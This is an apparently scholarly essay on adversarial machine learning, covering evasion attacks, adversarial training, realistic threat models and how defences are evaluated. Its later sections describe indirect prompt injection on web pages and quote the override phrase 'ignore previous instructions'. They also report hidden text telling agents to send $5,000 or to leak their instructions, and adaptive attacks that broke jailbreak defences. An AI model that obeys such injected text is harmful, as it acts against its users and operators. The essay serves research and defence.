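Adding five to ten keywords to a file was nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who did not have the detector and trained a substitute on just 100 files did only slightly worse. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, because their scores hardly changed across large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. The attack worked much better when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pushed the file to resemble known legitimate files.

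Another group had already drawn the wrong conclusion from a failed attack. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear PDF detector, and suggested that nonlinearity made the detector robust. The strategy suited linear detectors but was too simple for nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method themselves and found that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too. Researchers later repeated the mistake many times with defences for image classifiers.

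### The second start

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to similar attacks from another direction. They wanted to understand what deep neural networks, which have many layers and had recently become the best image classifiers, actually learn. They expected a good classifier to ignore tiny changes to a picture, and they looked for the smallest change that would make it give a chosen wrong answer:

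minimise ‖*r*‖₂, subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here *x* is the original image, written as a list of *m* pixel values, and *r* is the change to each of them. The size of the change, ‖*r*‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The classifier is *f*, and *l* is the wrong label. The last condition keeps every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so the result is still an image. The exact answer is hard to find, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it.

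"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" reported that small changes chosen to mislead a network worked on every network and every image tried. In one test, changes that were hard to see made a network classify a varied set of photographs as ostriches. Random changes were far less effective. A classifier still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right after so much random noise was added that people could hardly read them, but it got none right with adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large.

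Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples made using one network also fooled others, even networks trained on different data. The rates varied widely. Examples made for one small digit classifier caused an error rate of only 6.6% in a slightly larger one, but stronger random noise caused no errors there. An attacker without access to the target model might therefore be able to make adversarial examples using a substitute.

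*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, and many tiny changes add up when an input has many parts. Others had suspected that the networks were too irregular.

Consider a linear classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The attacker may change each pixel by at most *ε*, so they raise every pixel with a positive weight by *ε* and lower every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change pushes the score up. If there are *n* pixels and the mean absolute weight is *m*, the score rises by *ε* × *m* × *n*. For an image of 10,000 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.03 per pixel, that gives

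0.03 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 3

A change of 0.03 is about 8 steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, which is hard to notice. But if the classifier labels an image "cat" whenever its score is above 0, an image that scored −2 now scores +1 and is labeled "cat". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, they typically move the score by only 0.03 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.03, a hundredth as much. Someone who tests a classifier with random noise could therefore easily miss the problem.

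The same idea gives a quick attack on a neural network, the fast gradient sign method:

*η* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

*J* measures the network's error on image *x* with correct label *y*, and *θ* now stands for the network's parameters. ∇ₓ means the gradient with respect to the pixels. Its sign gives only the direction to change each pixel, up or down, and *η* is the resulting change to the image. The attack needs one gradient calculation. With *ε* at 0.25, people can see the change to a handwritten digit but can still read the digit. At that setting, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

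Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic is correct for linear classifiers and shows that a model needs no unusual property to have adversarial examples. It is much less certain that linearity is the main cause in deep networks, and the attack's success does not settle the question. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks are linear near an image, and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces.

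### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their attack as a defence. During training they gave the network both ordinary images and freshly made adversarial ones, with equal weight. Its error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise instead left the error rate at 86% or more. However, they tested the network mainly with the quick attack it had trained on, and a stronger attacker could do better.

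Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, decided first what a robust network should achieve and then trained for it. They wrote the aim as

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out:

- *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label.
- *δ* is the attacker's change to the image, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than *ε*.
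- *L* is the loss, a measure of the network's error on the altered image. The attacker picks the *δ* that makes it as large as possible.
- E is the average over images and labels from the usual data distribution.
- *θ* is the network's parameters. The developer picks them to make that average as small as possible.

In adversarial training, the program finds a change to each image in a batch that increases the model's error, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered images, and moves on to the next batch. To find the changes, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign step many times and moves the image back into the allowed set whenever a step takes it outside.

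If the loss is small for every change in *S*, no attack within *S* can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses. This is hard to check, because gradient methods find one harmful change and there may be a worse one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients would not find a much worse change, and compared limiting attackers to gradients with cryptography's limit on computing time. The comparison is reasonable as a definition, but their evidence was a pattern in experiments and did not rest on a hard mathematical problem.

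Their best network for handwritten digits classified more than 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach" and invited others to attack both networks.

The formula also keeps much of the i.i.d. assumption. The images still come from the usual distribution, and the attacker can only change each one slightly, whereas a spammer can write an entirely new email.

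### A disputed starting date

By the time Mądry and colleagues published, many papers were implicitly dating adversarial machine learning from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their work at a conference. Biggio and Roli call this the primary misconception about the field. They trace it to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and point to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2007 and to an annual workshop on AI and security that was held for the tenth time in 2017.

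They also complain that the newcomers rediscovered known results. Biggio's group had published gradient-based evasion in 2013, using substitute models and repeated steps with a limit on the total change. Deep learning researchers later presented both techniques as new. Biggio and Roli also see little difference between adversarial training and Dalvi and colleagues' earlier retraining on simulated attacks.

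Biggio and Roli have an interest in this argument, since much of the neglected work is their own. But the publication dates support them, and they are careful to describe Szegedy and colleagues' discovery as independent. That discovery also showed that the best image classifiers in the world failed on pictures that looked unchanged, which would have surprised more people than a criminal's ability to disguise a PDF file.

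Biggio and Roli's more important complaint is that many researchers came to treat small changes as part of the definition of an attack. Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change because they wanted to know how sensitive networks were. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker would make as large a change as the situation allows, to be surer of success. A file that barely passes as harmless will be caught if the defender makes the detector slightly stricter. They would prefer researchers to plot accuracy against the strength of the attack, since a classifier may stay accurate under small changes but fail under larger ones.

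### Why the small change caught on

Part of the explanation is documented. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot write that machine learning researchers measured progress partly by accuracy on benchmark datasets. They also give a reason for keeping changes small. If someone paints a yield symbol over a stop sign, a classifier that reports a yield sign has made no mistake, so researchers learn something about the classifier only if a human would still see a stop sign. Mądry and colleagues list two advantages of their formula, a clear goal and a numerical measure of robustness.

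These features plausibly drew researchers towards the small-change problem, though this is an interpretation. If an altered photograph still shows a stop sign, its old label is still correct, and a program can score thousands of attacks without anyone looking at the pictures. Scoring an altered spam message properly would mean finding out whether it still sells anything. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this by assigning the spammer a fixed penalty per word. Image researchers also had public datasets, and the software they used to train networks already computed gradients. A small group could take a standard dataset, choose a value of *ε* and publish an accuracy figure for others to beat. Apruzzese and colleagues found that later papers emphasised computer vision and benchmarks, which fits this account but would also fit others. Deep learning was growing quickly in any case, and the ostrich result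 was startling enough to attract people by itself.

The formula was convenient, but it simplified the attacker. The spammer modelled in 2004 weighed lost sales against the chance of getting through, while the attacker in Mądry and colleagues' formula has no expenses and obeys a limit that Gilmer and colleagues soon criticised as unlike anything real attackers face. The problem was also hard to solve, even though it was well defined. In the 2025 lecture, Biggio described the field's work up to 2024 as "toy problems with clear mathematical formulation" and judged that more than twenty years had brought only small progress, because reliable evaluation was so difficult.

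## Do real attackers behave as adversarial machine learning papers assume?

In Mądry and colleagues' formula, the attacker receives a photograph, may change each pixel by at most *ε*, and wants the classifier to mislabel it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who would attack a real system under those rules. They included Ian Goodfellow, whose own attack had helped popularise the small-change problem. They found well over fifty papers that followed the rules, and they objected to the defences that researchers offered as security.

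They sorted attackers by what each could submit to the system, from the most restricted to the least.

| Set of moves | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose, changed so little that a person cannot tell | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast |
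| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | An ordinary-sounding advertisement that makes a voice assistant buy something |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, which must still advertise, or malware, which must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirated broadcast is a pay-per-view boxing match, which somebody streams to people who have not paid. The platform runs a program that compares streams with the original. The pirate has to show this fight because the audience wants it, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture, a thick border or a recording of a television screen, so the pirate can make visible changes and lose few of them. Pirates already use such tricks, and a limit on how much each pixel can change describes them badly.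 Even moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, usually counts as a large change, because so many pixels take on a neighbour's value.

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might prefer an invisible change, because it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make a change invisible can make a visible one, or start from a different picture. The papers' usual example was a stop sign with subtle alterations that a self-driving car misreads. Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. At a guarded door with face recognition, an intruder would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which also fools the guard,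 to patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

Gilmer and colleagues did not extend their criticism to earlier research on spam and malware, and they accepted that small changes could be worth studying for reasons other than security. They based the criticism on imagined scenarios, which they called sketches, so testing it required people who could observe real systems from the inside.

### Inside deployed systems

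In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft Research, attacked deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. They had access to all of the code and every model parameter. The weaknesses they found were often in ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next would process data it was not designed to handle.

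Evtimov and colleagues judged unsophisticated attacks more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. They also found that attackers seldom succeed on the first attempt, even with full knowledge. They suggested refusing to answer anyone who sends several bad inputs in a row, a precaution that benchmark accuracy cannot reflect.

Facebook's defence against spam has the same character. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at its parent company Meta, follow a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link. A typical paper would give this spammer one classifier to beat, which examines the image and immediately reveals its decision. Facebook has four layers:

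1. *Automation.* Is a script doing this? This layer stops the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need.
2. *Access.* Did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. *Activity.* Does the account behave like a spammer's, for instance in how fast it acts and whom it contacts?
4. *Application.* Does the content itself break the rules? The image and text classifiers that researchers usually study are here.

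A spammer who fails usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook's response also varies. It may ban the account, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. A suspicious score in one layer can quietly tighten the limits in another. Lowd and Meek's attacker, who kept whichever changes got a test message through, would have trouble learning anything from these responses. But Apruzzese and colleagues warn that a complicated system is not necessarily robust, and their next case is a commercial product that struggled with crude tricks.

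### Phishing pages in July 2022

To find out whether criminals use adversarial examples, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then turned to a security company whose detector uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate well-known sites to steal passwords. The detector sends any page it cannot classify with confidence to a human analyst.

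In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174 connected with the 40 most imitated sites. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots and asked of each whether it could be an adversarial example. They stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded were simply unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. Among the 100 they counted these tactics:

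| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images at once | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tactics. None of the tactics requires a gradient, and many of them stop software from reading the company's name in an image, a kind of trick phishers have used for decades.

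This is good evidence that low-effort methods can confuse a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses more demanding ones. The researchers chose the pages by eye, so they would have missed changes too small to see. They also looked only at pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A page that fooled it completely would have been labeled harmless with high confidence and never reached an analyst. The network that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled gave its wrong answers with very high confidence, so the attacks in the papers may be the ones this search was likely to miss.

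A blurred logo on a phishing page could be the attacker's guess or the product of an optimisation program, and Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they could be sure only by asking the attacker. They conclude that phishers mostly guess, based on the economic argument that few people pay for a sophisticated method when a simple one works.

### What an attack costs

Researchers often measure the effort a black-box attack takes by the number of queries it sends to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues checked that measure against a public contest from 2021. Contestants had to rewrite the code of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same in a browser but all seven detectors put its probability of being phishing below 0.1. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had used: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982.

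By that measure, the winning attack took about half as much effort as the one in third place. But the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who sent their last entry on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. That makes 84 person-days against 12, or seven times as many (Apruzzese and colleagues say eight). The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in effort, because the winners spent part of the time waiting to see how their rivals did. They had planned an attack that needed many queries and dropped it when they saw how few the leader was using.

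The fourth team used a program to make its 9,982 queries, which probably took little human work. A criminal who can query a detector freely might well prefer that method to the winner's, but it would be the worst of the four against Facebook's first layer. How much each query burdens an attacker depends on the system under attack, so a count of queries means little by itself.

Adversarial machine learning research relied heavily on neural networks and images, and it rarely tested real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers and found that only 20% experimented on real machine learning systems. Only 5% tested on malware, phishing or network intrusions, and 27% did not mention economics. Papers also defined basic terms differently. In one paper, a black-box attacker had no knowledge of the model and no similar data, while in another the attacker started with ready-trained models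 for the same task.

They also found papers moving closer to practice. In one, the attacker alters a large picture so that it shows something else once the system shrinks it for the classifier. The attack succeeds even though the classifier labels the small picture correctly, so a threat model that covers only the classifier would miss it.

Practitioners sometimes object to adversarial examples for reasons other than the effort the mathematics takes. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the optimisation takes little effort compared with engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale pattern. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when many more common attacks already get past its detectors.

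### What outsiders can reach

Surveys from those years suggest that many companies had not yet weighed the costs. In 2020, as Apruzzese and colleagues recount, Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about attacks on machine learning, and most did not know how to respond. Boenisch and colleagues reported in 2021 that many developers had never thought about securing their models. In 2022 a survey asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general reaction was "Why do so?" The consultancy Gartner had predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022.

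Apruzzese and colleagues read these surveys as evidence that practitioners give the threat a low priority, but some of the answers could equally have come from people who knew too little about it to judge its importance. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed developers in 2022 and concluded that most did not understand enough to secure their systems, and a third felt insecure about the subject.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked a more useful question. They had 271 practitioners describe what an outsider could see or change in their systems, and compared the answers with the requirements of six much-studied attacks:

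- poisoning the training data to make a model worse;
- planting a backdoor, so that a chosen pattern triggers a chosen answer;
- evasion;
- stealing a model by copying its answers;
- working out whether a particular record was in the training data;
- inferring a sensitive property of the training data.

Each attack was possible against some of the systems, but the papers' assumptions tended to be "too generous" to the attacker. White-box evasion was possible in 4.1% of cases and black-box evasion in 34.6%. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, where a stranger could tamper with it, and most took a smaller share or a much larger one.

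The practitioners also tended to allow outsiders either very few queries or an unlimited number. About 36% allowed none, roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of eleven black-box evasion attacks needed. An attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit, so the mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% figure alone would indicate.

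However, almost half of the practitioners took someone else's model and trained it further on their own data, so an attacker could target them by tampering with the original model, without needing their data.

Grosse and colleagues measured opportunities for attack, which attackers may never use. They collected the answers between April and July 2023 and did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Their figures therefore describe systems from before the spread of LLM agents, many of which accept text from anyone who can send an email or publish a web page.

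### The case for assuming the worst

Researchers can reasonably reply that today's attackers are responding to today's defences. A phisher blurs a logo because blurring works, and if the detector learns to read blurred logos, the phisher will try something else, just as Schneier's thief moves to the next cheapest way into the safe. Attacks also get easier to carry out. The first person to build one may need months and a doctorate, but after that anyone can download the program. Biggio and Roli therefore advise designers to simulate attacks before criminals attempt them. Relying on attackers not knowing the model also violates Kerckhoffs's principle, since somebody may steal the model or train a good substitute.

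Apruzzese and colleagues accept much of this. They think it appropriate for researchers to test against attackers with perfect knowledge, and say only that companies with limited budgets may reasonably deal with common threats first.

A defence that holds against a strong attacker should also hold against a weaker one, but only if the researchers allowed the strong attacker every move the weaker one can make. In the small-change problem, the attacker knows every parameter of the model but may not crop the picture, which a pirate who knows nothing about the model can do. Evtimov and colleagues therefore concluded that the known defences gave no guarantee against the attacks most likely to occur.

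The dispute is therefore more about what attackers may do than about how much they know. Researchers could keep assuming an all-knowing attacker and allow many more moves, but they would lose the convenient scoring that made the small-change problem popular. Gilmer and colleagues were willing to consider hypothetical future threats, as long as anyone who studied a set of rules for security reasons could give at least one plausible example of an attacker who would follow them.

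### Prompt injection on the open web

LLM agents have since become a new test case for both fields' assumptions. Researchers can use a model's gradients to find text that steers it, often text that looks like gibberish, but anyone who can write can also tell the model what to do in ordinary language. Researchers often break agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported on four teams that did so within ten days in July 2026. These demonstrations can't show which method criminals choose.

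The most detailed evidence comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and used two other search services to find more. After checking the matches and removing tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they had 15,387 injections. About one page in 124,000 in the archive contained one.

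The injections were crude and repetitive. Fifty-four templates covered 95% of them, and 99% directly told the model to drop its task and do something else. The most common template asked for random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, so the attackers didn't have to make the text look normal to a human reader or keep it close to an original. These attacks are much closer to the unconstrained end of Gilmer and colleagues' table than to the small-change problem.

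Khodayari and colleagues classified 8,894 of the injections as attempts to disrupt or degrade an AI system's output, 1,521 as attempts to promote a product, person or website, and only 13 as attempts to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. Thousands more were defensive. Some told AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and others tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI filling in a form to include a particular word. In the archive, four-fifths of the injections were in material that the site's own operator had published.

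A threat model that lists only criminals would leave out legitimate companies, whose defences can be hard to separate from attacks. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* reported that the large cloud provider had sent agents prompts seeking local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop.

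Google searched several monthly snapshots of the same public archive and described its results in April 2026. Google too found mostly pranks, experiments, and attempts to improve a site's standing in AI answers or to keep AI systems away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. Google saw a few attempts to steal data, but no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it is hard to know how much that matters without the underlying count.

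Some cases are clearly criminal. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page selling "military glasses" that the team first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 injections aimed at any AI system that reviews advertisements, including a claim that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. The scammer hid the text by making it invisibly small, printing it white on white or placing it off the screen. Some versions swapped letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, much as spammers once wrote "st4rt", and others repeated the command in several languages. Other sites contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account or to buy running shoes.

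The scammer clearly put effort into disguise and variety, which is close to what Berlin had predicted. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed advertisement checker. Its broader figures need more caution. It classified 85.2% of the methods for overcoming a model's safeguards as social engineering, such as false claims of authority, but it gave percentages without totals, and its parent company sells protection against these attacks. It also rated severity by what would happen if an agent obeyed, so a hidden line reading "delete your database" counted as critical, whereas Google considered a similar command unlikely to succeed.

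Low success rates may explain why criminals have invested so little. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. Smaller models reading plain text complied most often, in up to 8% of trials. When the page kept its formatting code, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. As an invented example, suppose that one visiting agent in a thousand can make payments unsupervised and that 1% of those obey. A demand for $5,000 then earns an average of five cents per agent visit (5,000 × 0.001 × 0.01). If agents visit at all, that easily covers the cost of typing one sentence, but it would not pay for months of engineering.

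So far the evidence supports those who expected real attackers to use simple methods, but it has the same limitation as the phishing study. Khodayari and colleagues and Google both searched for known phrases, as did the security company Forcepoint, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. A string found by an optimisation program would probably contain none of those phrases. The archive also leaves out private email and most social media, where someone targeting a particular victim would be more likely to send an injection. The searches show that attackers often use plain language, but they don't rule out the use of gradients.

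Indirect prompt injection also lends some support to the argument for preparing early. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in 2023, more than two years before Unit 42 reported the scam advertisement. Their warning was useful because they assumed a realistic attacker, one who can put text where a model will read it.

Sophisticated attacks may already be becoming more worthwhile. Google expects attacks to become both more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more capable, which makes them more valuable to hijack, and because criminals can automate their own work. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. If models get better at ignoring plain injected instructions, attackers will have more reason to use the methods in the research papers.

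## What counts as evidence that a defence works?

It is hard to show whether models are getting better at ignoring injected instructions, because security is what Saltzer and Schroeder called a negative requirement. A thousand failed attacks may only mean that nobody tried the right one. Security engineers have dealt with this through proofs, inspections and layers of protection, while machine learning researchers have mostly relied on measurement.

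### Proof, certificates and layers

To prove a program secure, engineers write a mathematical specification of what it may do, describe mathematically what its code does, and have a computer check that the code always follows the specification. The work grows quickly with the program's size, so they attempt it only for a small trusted computing base, such as a kernel that contains a reference monitor.

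The best-known example is the operating system kernel seL4. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C matched their specification. The proof rules out whole classes of error, whatever an attacker does. It took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, and assumed that the hardware, the compiler and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. It therefore does not cover Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws announced in 2018 that let one program read another's data. A proof also cannot make up for a bad specification. A verified kernel would let an email assistant forward the salary file if the assistant had permission to read files and send mail.

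Few suppliers can afford such a proof, but buyers still need a way to compare products. In 1983 the US Defense Department published rating criteria known as the Orange Book. Ratings ran from D, the lowest, to A1. A system rated B3 needed a reference monitor small enough to analyse. A1 required the same security features as B3 but stronger evidence, including a formal specification of the design and a proof that the design was consistent with the security policy. Engineers still had to argue informally that the code matched the design. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years on a system intended for A1 and cancelled it in 1990 before selling any copies.

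In the 1990s, the United States, Canada and several European governments merged their national schemes into the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. The supplier writes a "security target", which lists the threats the product should resist, the functions that resist them, and assumptions about how customers will use it. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document at one of seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, which is mainly functional testing, to EAL7, which includes formal verification of the design. The laboratory also attacks the product and rates the difficulty of an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, access and product knowledge it requires, which measures effort much more fully than counting queries does.

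A higher assurance level means more evidence for the supplier's claims, but those claims may be modest. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against a standard set of requirements written for a well-managed community of users who were not hostile. The certificate was therefore little evidence that the system could withstand Anderson's malicious user. It also covered only particular versions and settings, and Microsoft kept issuing patches.

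Because any safeguard may fail, security engineers also use several at once, a practice called defence in depth. A company might filter incoming mail, limit what a compromised laptop can reach, and watch for unusual transfers. If an attack has a 1% chance of passing each of two layers, and the layers fail independently, it has a 0.01% chance of passing both. But engineers rarely have proof that layers fail independently, and one stolen administrator's password might open both. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested the idea on image classifiers by combining several weak defences. The combinations were not significantly harder to beat than their parts, and adversarial examples designed for one defence often worked on others.

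### What machine learning researchers measure

For image classifiers, the usual measure is accuracy under attack, the share of images the model still gets right after an attacker has altered them. For language models, it is usually the attack success rate. Both depend on which attacks were tried. A better attack can only lower the accuracy or raise the success rate, so a published figure is the defender's best case.

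Certified robustness comes at the problem from the other side. For a particular image, a certificate guarantees that no change up to a stated size will alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave a tight guarantee in 2019 for a method called randomized smoothing:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each, with standard deviation *σ*.
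2. Classify all the copies and take the most common answer.
3. Estimate *p*, the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer, erring on the low side.

If *p* is above one half, no change *r* can alter the answer as long as

‖*r*‖₂ < *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the guarantee holds if the attacker's change is smaller than 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. The method works because a small change to the original moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of them still get the same answer. Since *p* is estimated from random samples, Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance that a given certificate would be wrong.

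Certified accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right with a certificate. It relates to the other measure as follows:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best possible attack ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

A certificate guarantees a correct answer only against changes up to a set size, which can be very small. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against changes of size up to 0.5. A typical input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A change of 0.5 spread evenly across them alters each number by 0.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0013, about a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The certificate does not cover a pirate who crops the picture. An equivalent limit is also hard to define for email, because the sender can write anything.

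Most proposed defences relied on heuristics without formal guarantees, according to *Security of Machine Learning*, a report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues on a 2022 seminar that brought together researchers from both fields. The case for such a defence depends on how hard its evaluators tried to break it.

### Forty-four defences

By 2017 many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial images correctly and were trying to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial images of digits made by an attacker who did not know it was there. An attacker who knew its parameters beat it every time with changes only about 10% larger. All ten detectors failed against attacks designed for them. Five added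 no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six were much weaker than believed even against an attacker unaware of them.

An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called adaptive. Researchers soon accepted that defences needed to withstand adaptive attacks, but a defence can also pass a test by disrupting the attack's search for adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven had gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless, for example because the defence altered each image randomly before classifying it. Attacks that followed the gradient therefore missed adversarial examples that still existed. Once Athalye and colleagues estimated useful gradients by other means, six of the seven defences, taken on their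 own, classified between 0% and 9% of images correctly. They only partly broke the seventh, which still classified 55% correctly.

The two remaining defences did not depend on this effect. One, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly, in line with its developers' claim. The other, a related method, classified 15% correctly. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with proofs.

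They also listed signs that an evaluation has gone wrong:

- An attacker who sees only the model's outputs does better than one who knows its internals.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- An attacker who may change the image without limit still sometimes fails.

The last should be impossible, because that attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. None of these checks proves that a defence is sound, but each can reveal that the attack was broken, in which case its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

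The advice changed what researchers did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that developers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen of the newer defences and broke them all, most so thoroughly that the defence added no protection. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

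Tramèr and colleagues describe good adaptive evaluation as closer to an investigation than to a standard test. The evaluator reads the paper and the code, forms a hypothesis about which component the defence really depends on, and builds the simplest attack that would exploit it. If the attack fails, the evaluator finds out why. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied, and they concluded that nobody can automate the process. This is a problem for machine learning, where researchers often compare results on a shared benchmark.

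Researchers working on language models then largely returned to fixed tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) criticised evaluators for reusing old lists of malicious prompts or running general-purpose attacks with small computing budgets. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using other models to write and improve the attacks. Some tests also used gradient-based methods or human attackers. None of the defences was robust, and more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

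Two defences that used careful prompting let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. A model trained to resist injection let through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. A defence that relied on a hidden second run of the model failed against 76% of attacks by an attacker who did not know about the second run, and 95% by one who did.

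| Paper | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors of adversarial images | All 10 broken |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 defences for image classifiers | 6 broken completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 defences for classifiers | All 13 broken |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 defences for language models | All 12 broken, most by over 90% of attacks |
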